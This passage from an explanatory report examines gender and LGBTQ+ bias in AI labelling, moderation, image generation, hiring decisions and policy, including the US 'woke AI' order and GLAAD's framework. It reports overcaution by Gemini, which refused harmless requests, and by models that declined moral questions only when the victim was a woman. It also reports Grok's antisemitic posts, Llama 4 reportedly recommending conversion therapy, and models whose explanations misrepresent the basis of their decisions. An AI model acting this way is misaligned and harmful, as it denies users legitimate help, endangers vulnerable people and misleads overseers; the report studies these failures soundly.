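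The definitions improved results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. Even the improvements may not reflect better understanding. Adding a line to the policy for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to say that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model therefore became more lenient towards real insults too.

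ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reclaimed uses that a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would score higher, at 0.74.

The models' explanations changed more reliably than their decisions. When given the definitions, the models repeated words such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and used "reclamatory" even when explaining why a slur was derogatory. A developer who checked only the explanations could easily believe that a model had understood the policy.

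All the systems did worst on the n-word, which Chance and Chang see as a sign that moderation fails Black users most. That may be true, but the scores could also be low because people disagreed about how to label the word. Agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed was highest for the b-word (0.21), lower for the f-word (0.10) and no better than chance for the n-word (−0.03). With so little agreement, the majority label is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent system could not match it reliably.

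### Effects on a chatbot's answers

All of these experiments measured labels or classifiers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of generated text. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypes and three other qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the researchers' statistical model, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

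Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on women's ratings and, separately, on the same number of men's ratings. Toxicity scores, assigned by GPT-4o-mini, were about 3.5 percentage points lower for the models trained on women's ratings. So the choice of labellers affects what a model writes, but only slightly.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

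| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. Some of the difference in results comes from the amount of data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so training only on unanimous ratings left about 260 of the 1,761 answers, while using every rating gave the models 5,475 examples. But the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging worked clearly better than majority voting, since both produce one label per answer. If one rater finds an answer very toxic, that rating still affects the average, whereas a majority vote discards it.

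The rating scale also mattered. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted them to "agree" or "disagree". A developer can make changes like this without deciding whose opinion is right.

The experiment did not compare LGBTQ+ raters with others, and its main results concern toxicity, not stereotypes. All raters received the same instructions. None of these studies changed the written instructions about gender or sexuality and then measured what a generative model produced. The closest evidence comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who altered the labels directly and found that chatbots learned the bias.

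### Describing pictures without naming a gender

People who label pictures often have to choose "man" or "woman" based on someone's appearance. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggests in a guideline on diversity in AI that they label visible features such as a beard, makeup or a dress instead. A labeller would describe a picture as "a person with a beard and red lipstick" without stating the person's gender.

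This would prevent labellers from misgendering people they know nothing about, and it would give an image model examples that don't fit into two gender categories. CSIRO wrote the guideline with face analysis in mind and does not report testing the idea.

The change could also cause problems for an image model. A model trained on captions that never include the word "woman" can't learn what a user who types it wants. Makeup and dresses also correlate with gender, so a model could keep its stereotypes even if the captions omit the word. Researchers would find these stereotypes harder to detect, because studies such as the one by Girrbach and colleagues rely on gender labels to count who appears. A developer could avoid some of these problems by keeping the gender when the original caption states it and describing only visible features when it doesn't.

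### Company rules at Meta and xAI

Companies rarely publish their labelling instructions, but some of their rules are public. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hateful conduct rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The new version allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta cited political and religious debate about these subjects and argued that its old rules had restricted too much ordinary discussion. LGBTQ+ organisations such as GLAAD objected that the change permits abuse.

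Meta's new rules cover what users post, not what a chatbot writes. Under these rules, a moderator would mark "gay people are mentally ill" as allowed. These decisions could still affect a generative model if Meta used them to train a classifier that filters training data, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, reportedly gave its labellers, whom it calls tutors, instructions about model answers. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* republishes a Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One sample prompt was the question of whether it is acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

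A labeller could want a model to answer "yes" to that question without being hostile to trans people, since almost anything is better than a nuclear war. The general instruction is a bigger problem because it is so vague. The document defines wokeness partly as being "actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", which could describe any well-informed answer about discrimination. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that labellers with so little guidance will mostly apply their own politics.

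Other parts of the instructions are more even-handed. CBS News reported that the documents also said Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but that labellers should avoid answers that credit both sides of a debate when only one has merit. People who find mainstream chatbots too progressive could see this as a correction, and QueerAF made a similar complaint about false balance from the opposite point of view. The instruction doesn't specify which debates have only one side with merit.

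It is unclear whether the labelling instructions changed what Grok writes about gender or sexuality. Grok's best-known failure, in July 2025, probably had a different cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler just after xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction was part of the system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before a conversation, which a company can change without new labels or training. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. To measure the effect of the labelling instructions, xAI would have to train the same model twice, once on labels made with the instructions and once on labels made without them, and compare the answers under the same system prompt.

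## Over-correction and the dispute over the goal: Gemini's images and the United States order on neutral AI

Attempts to reduce bias can overshoot. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers after the company tuned it to show a range of people. Researchers have since found that many text models favour women over equally qualified men. It is unclear whether training data or labels caused either result.

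These examples have become part of a political dispute about what an unbiased model would do. The US government treats much deliberate correction as bias, while the LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD argues that companies can't stay neutral when the data contains prejudice.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within about three weeks, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

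Google executive Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image models, such as violent pictures, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

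"Tuning" could mean fine-tuning on selected pictures, training on labellers' preferences, or using a hidden instruction to add words to the user's request. Raghavan doesn't specify which, but he describes the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests a change to the product rather than to Imagen's training data. The case shows that a correction can go badly wrong, but it is poor evidence about the effects of changing data or labels, because Google may have changed neither.

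Google brought back images of people later in 2024, starting with paying users.

### Adding diversity to prompts

OpenAI had introduced a similar correction in 2022. It had already filtered and reweighted DALL·E 2's training data, but the new technique worked "at the system level", outside the training data and labels. It took effect when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both fit.

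A correction of this kind takes little effort, and a company can withdraw it without retraining the model. Its weakness is that a rule that only checks for missing gender words will treat "a medieval pope" like "a firefighter" and may produce a female pope, even though medieval popes were men. Gemini's historical pictures are what such a rule would produce, though Google has not confirmed that it used one.

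### Who wrote this sentence?

The Gemini case inspired tests of whether text models over-correct too. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) used 20 pairs of sentences that imitated a young child's writing, including the spelling mistakes. In each pair, one sentence suggested that the writer was a girl and the other that the writer was a boy, for example by mentioning a favourite doll or a Superman figure. Three pairs stated the writer's gender outright. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of each sentence ten times.

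They scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, then measured the average distance between the answers and the stereotype. A score of 0 means that the model always followed the stereotype. If F is the score for the feminine sentences and M the score for the masculine ones, the share of girls among all the imagined writers is

½ + (M − F)/2.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer models, mostly in May 2026. The table shows the original three models and six of the newer ones. The last column, calculated with the formula above, counts each non-binary writer as half a girl.

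| Model | F (feminine sentences) | M (masculine sentences) | Share of girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 | 61% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 35% |

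All three older OpenAI models imagined more girls than boys. Three of the newer models, including Gemini, leaned clearly towards boys. Two leaned towards girls, although the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant without the three pairs that stated a gender. The other five, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed no significant difference.

Fulgu and Capraro suggest that OpenAI's training had encouraged the models to include girls in boys' activities but not boys in girls' activities. Their measure can't confirm this, because the difference between M and F in the formula depends only on how often a model assigns girls to sentences overall. A model that assigned girls more often to every sentence would produce the same pattern. Adding sentences with no stereotype, such as "I had soup for lunch", would help separate the two explanations.

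One of their results does point to deliberate inclusion. Given a child's account of drawing himself as a boy with blond curls, GPT-3.5 described a girl in nine of ten responses, and five of those nine cited diversity as a reason. But a lean towards girls in one task doesn't carry over to others. In the animal stories by Finkley and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote far more male characters than female ones.

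### Violence against women and men

Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They expected a larger gender gap for abuse than for torture, because abuse is more central to debates about women's rights and so more likely to have come up in fine-tuning. Bolzoni and Capraro asked their ten models the same questions, 50 times each. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

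| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 1.00 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
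| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Six of the ten newer models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none did the reverse. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 also sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. The ratings are more consistent than the result for children's sentences, though the gap ranges from a quarter of a point to six points.

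The wording may explain part of it. "Abuse a woman" suggests sexual or domestic violence more strongly than "abuse a man" does, so a model could be judging different acts. A further experiment by Fulgu and Capraro avoids this problem by keeping the act identical. In its story, a bomb expert can get a disarming code only by kidnapping an innocent person and using physical violence. GPT-4's average rating was 1.75 when a man attacked a woman and 6.40 when a woman attacked a man. When attacker and victim had the same gender, the averages were 3.85 for men and 3.10 for women (calculated from the published differences). Gender must have made the difference, but the experiment used one story with 20 answers per version, and the 2026 study did not repeat it.

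GPT-4 did not distinguish by gender when the researchers asked it to rank the same acts from worst to least bad. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar gap between stated views and choices in their tests on transgender patients.

The 2026 results weaken the explanation based on women's rights debates, because GPT-5.5 had almost as large a gap for torture as for abuse. Models might instead have learned the preference from ordinary text. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. They also cite *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that ten models described men's misconduct more punitively than the same misconduct by women. The questions people ask chatbots, such as about a quarrel with a partner, are closer to those cases than to a nuclear apocalypse.

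### Job applicants

Hiring tests matter more in practice, since companies already use language models to screen applications. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose the better of two CVs for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped, so a model unaffected by gender would choose women half the time.

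In results that first appeared in a 2025 preprint, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 significantly favoured women. If a model picks the same CV when the names are swapped, it has chosen one man and one woman. The 6.9-point excess over 50% therefore means that the share of pairs in which models picked the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which they picked the man both times.

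The preference rose to 58.9% when the CVs stated the applicant's gender. It disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names and was negligible when the models rated each CV separately. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, with models choosing the first one 63.5% of the time. The models also still followed old stereotypes, favouring women more strongly in occupations that employ more women (correlation 0.48).

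Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, extended the method to decisions such as promotions, mortgages and evictions. Twenty models chose women for 56.4% of the desirable outcomes and men for 51.3% of the undesirable ones, which is close to even. The models showed no significant preference in the two medical scenarios among the desirable outcomes, but they blamed men more often in relationship disputes.

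In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions can prevent such preferences. Telling models not to discriminate worked almost perfectly in a simple test, but preferences for women and for Black applicants returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and were generally smaller for gender than for race. Neither gender nor race appeared in the models' written reasoning.

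The researchers then corrected four open models by editing their internal numbers. They found a direction in these numbers that separates texts about men from texts about women, and set every applicant to the midpoint between the two averages along it. If the averages were 2 for men and 4 for women, every applicant would get 3. The remaining gaps were mostly below one percentage point and always below 2.5. General ability hardly fell in two of the models, but another lost 3.7 points on a knowledge test.

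A larger audit suggests that the preference for women has shrunk. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked for a separate yes or no on each applicant. The table shows the share of men accepted minus the share of women accepted, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

| Model | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
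| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −0.67 |

Ten of the twelve models released since 2024 significantly favoured women, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap. None of the four models from 2026 had a gap above 0.7 points, which is small compared with the results from side-by-side comparisons. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Rozado also found little bias when models judged applicants one at a time.

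Gao and colleagues describe a reversal from favouring men to favouring women, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and another study found that older models already favoured women in hiring. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and found that they were 14% more likely overall to hire women than men. Most of the models still suggested lower pay for women, with an overall gap of less than three cents per dollar. Asking the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not reliably reduce either bias.

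By contrast, The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a test of six medium-sized open models on about 332,000 Indian job adverts, in which most models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. The models had to choose between a man and a woman for each advert, so stereotypes about who does which job could affect their choices more than when they have two detailed CVs to compare. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, similarly suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the advert.

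### The unknown cause

None of these studies traced the preference for women to particular data, labels or prompts. Gao and colleagues, like Fulgu and Capraro, suspect the training that follows pretraining, while Rozado leaves the question open. Their suspicion is plausible because Gaebler and colleagues showed that chatbots learn a gender bias from biased labels, but pretraining text, labelling guidelines and synthetic data generated by older models could all contribute.

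Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models favoured women and Black applicants because Meta's description of its culture included phrases about diversity. They ruled this out by deleting the phrases, which left the preference about as strong as before.

A better test would use an open model whose training data is public. Researchers could run the hiring test before and after each stage of training, then repeat the stage where the preference appears, leaving out the examples about gender. Bolzoni and Capraro note that outsiders can't see the commercial models' training data or safety measures, so only the companies could run this test on those models.

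### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, but leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

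The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to both. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs", discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as "transgenderism" and "unconscious bias".

The order describes one model, evidently Gemini, as having changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. It attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, which is more than Google has confirmed. The order also cites a model's answer that it would be wrong to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Fulgu and Capraro had reported this answer from GPT-4 a year earlier, and a similar question appears in xAI's instructions to labellers.

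The best argument for the order is that users can't see the judgements a developer builds into a model. A civil servant who asks for a historical picture or a summary of research needs an accurate one, and shouldn't have to guess whether the company adjusted it for a social purpose. The order also lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so in that respect it is closer to a disclosure rule than a ban.

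Critics object that nobody can say where ideology begins. A technologist quoted by NPR reporter Allyn (2025) asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination would now count as political. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable", and that companies would change what their models say to suit whoever is in power. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order's approach with China's state-driven one.

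The order's list of concepts is the hardest part to defend as neutral. A model can explain what unconscious bias is and how strong the evidence for it is without promoting any policy, so treating the concept itself as a distortion takes a side in the dispute. A defender of the order could reply that its binding principles cover only ideological judgements that a developer adds deliberately, so a factual explanation would still be acceptable.

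### The guidance for federal agencies

The later guidance is narrower. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. For every language model they buy, agencies must request four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data
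- resources for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may also ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the filters block and how the model performed in the vendor's own bias tests. The minimum list does not include labelling guidelines or preference data, so a company could comply without revealing the instructions that shaped its model's answers. For image generators like the one in Gemini, agencies need to use the guidance only to decide which documents to request, and only where practicable.

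Writing in *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to answer because the results of bias tests depend so much on their design. A vendor could truthfully report that its model shows almost no gender gap when assessing applicants one at a time, even if the same model favours women in side-by-side comparisons.

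Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules (Digital Policy Alert). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for putting the principles into its new contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office decides otherwise.

### GLAAD's framework

GLAAD published its own framework, *Build for Everyone*, in June 2026. Ellerton (2026) reports in *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* that the organisation is concerned about models trained on data in which queer people appear abnormal or their rights appear controversial. It also objects to systems that block legitimate queer content because they fail to account for context. It asks developers to keep people involved in oversight and to update training data as online hate changes.

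GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, argues that "neutrality is no longer an option." The strongest argument for this is that a model trained on prejudiced text isn't neutral to begin with. The sentence-pair tests and filtered web pages described earlier support that claim.

In the framework's most serious example, the parent of a child who had just come out reportedly asked Meta's Llama 4 for information, and the model recommended "conversion therapy", meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation. Medical organisations agree that this is neither effective nor safe and that it can lead to depression or suicide. Ellerton does not give the exact question or the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether this was a rare failure or a typical answer. A developer would need to know which it was to find the cause.

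Ellerton also cites a 2025 survey in which 73% of queer adults and 89% of trans people feared misinformation from AI. These figures don't measure how often models misinform people.

A critic could reply that "controversial" is sometimes accurate. People disagree about the rules for trans women in sport, and a chatbot that hid this would mislead its users, whichever side it took. If companies give up neutrality on such questions, their staff will decide which views count as prejudice. GLAAD's supporters can answer that reporting a disagreement about a law is different from treating gay people's existence as debatable. The distinction is reasonable, but labellers would need detailed guidelines to apply it consistently.

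### Where the two positions conflict

The Llama 4 answer would fail both standards. The US order requires accuracy, and recommending an ineffective and harmful treatment is inaccurate. Both sides also complain about needless refusals, one about refusals to produce pictures of white people and the other about refusals to produce queer content.

Some corrections of stereotypes should also be acceptable to both sides. Most American teachers are women, but one version of Stable Diffusion tested by Gupta and Brown drew mostly men. Matching the real share would make the pictures more accurate and less stereotyped. The conflict begins when a developer wants to go beyond the real share, for example by drawing equal numbers of male and female mechanics. This could fall under the order's definition of DEI as manipulating representation. A supporter would argue that pictures influence which jobs children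 imagine themselves doing, and that a drawing of one mechanic makes no claim about all mechanics.

Rozado describes a similar choice between individual and group fairness in decisions about people. Individual fairness means treating two equally qualified applicants alike, whatever their gender. Group fairness aims for similar outcomes across groups, which can require treating individuals differently. A model that favours women in hiring violates individual fairness. Someone who supports group fairness might also object, because the models favoured women even in occupations where women are already the majority. Rozado recommends hiding names and gender from the model while monitoring the results for each group, which partly satisfies both standards.

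### Bias in data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data more directly. Article 10 requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Gao and colleagues note that AI used in recruitment is classed as high-risk. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but its developer must document how it selected the training data and checked it for bias.

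The Act sets no target such as equal numbers of men and women. It allows developers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as sexual orientation when they can't otherwise find or correct a bias. That could make it easier to test for bias against gay people as well as women. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the ones for recruitment until as late as December 2027.

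Vought lets US agencies ask vendors about any modification they made to comply with another government's rules. A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States may therefore have to explain the changes it made for Europe.
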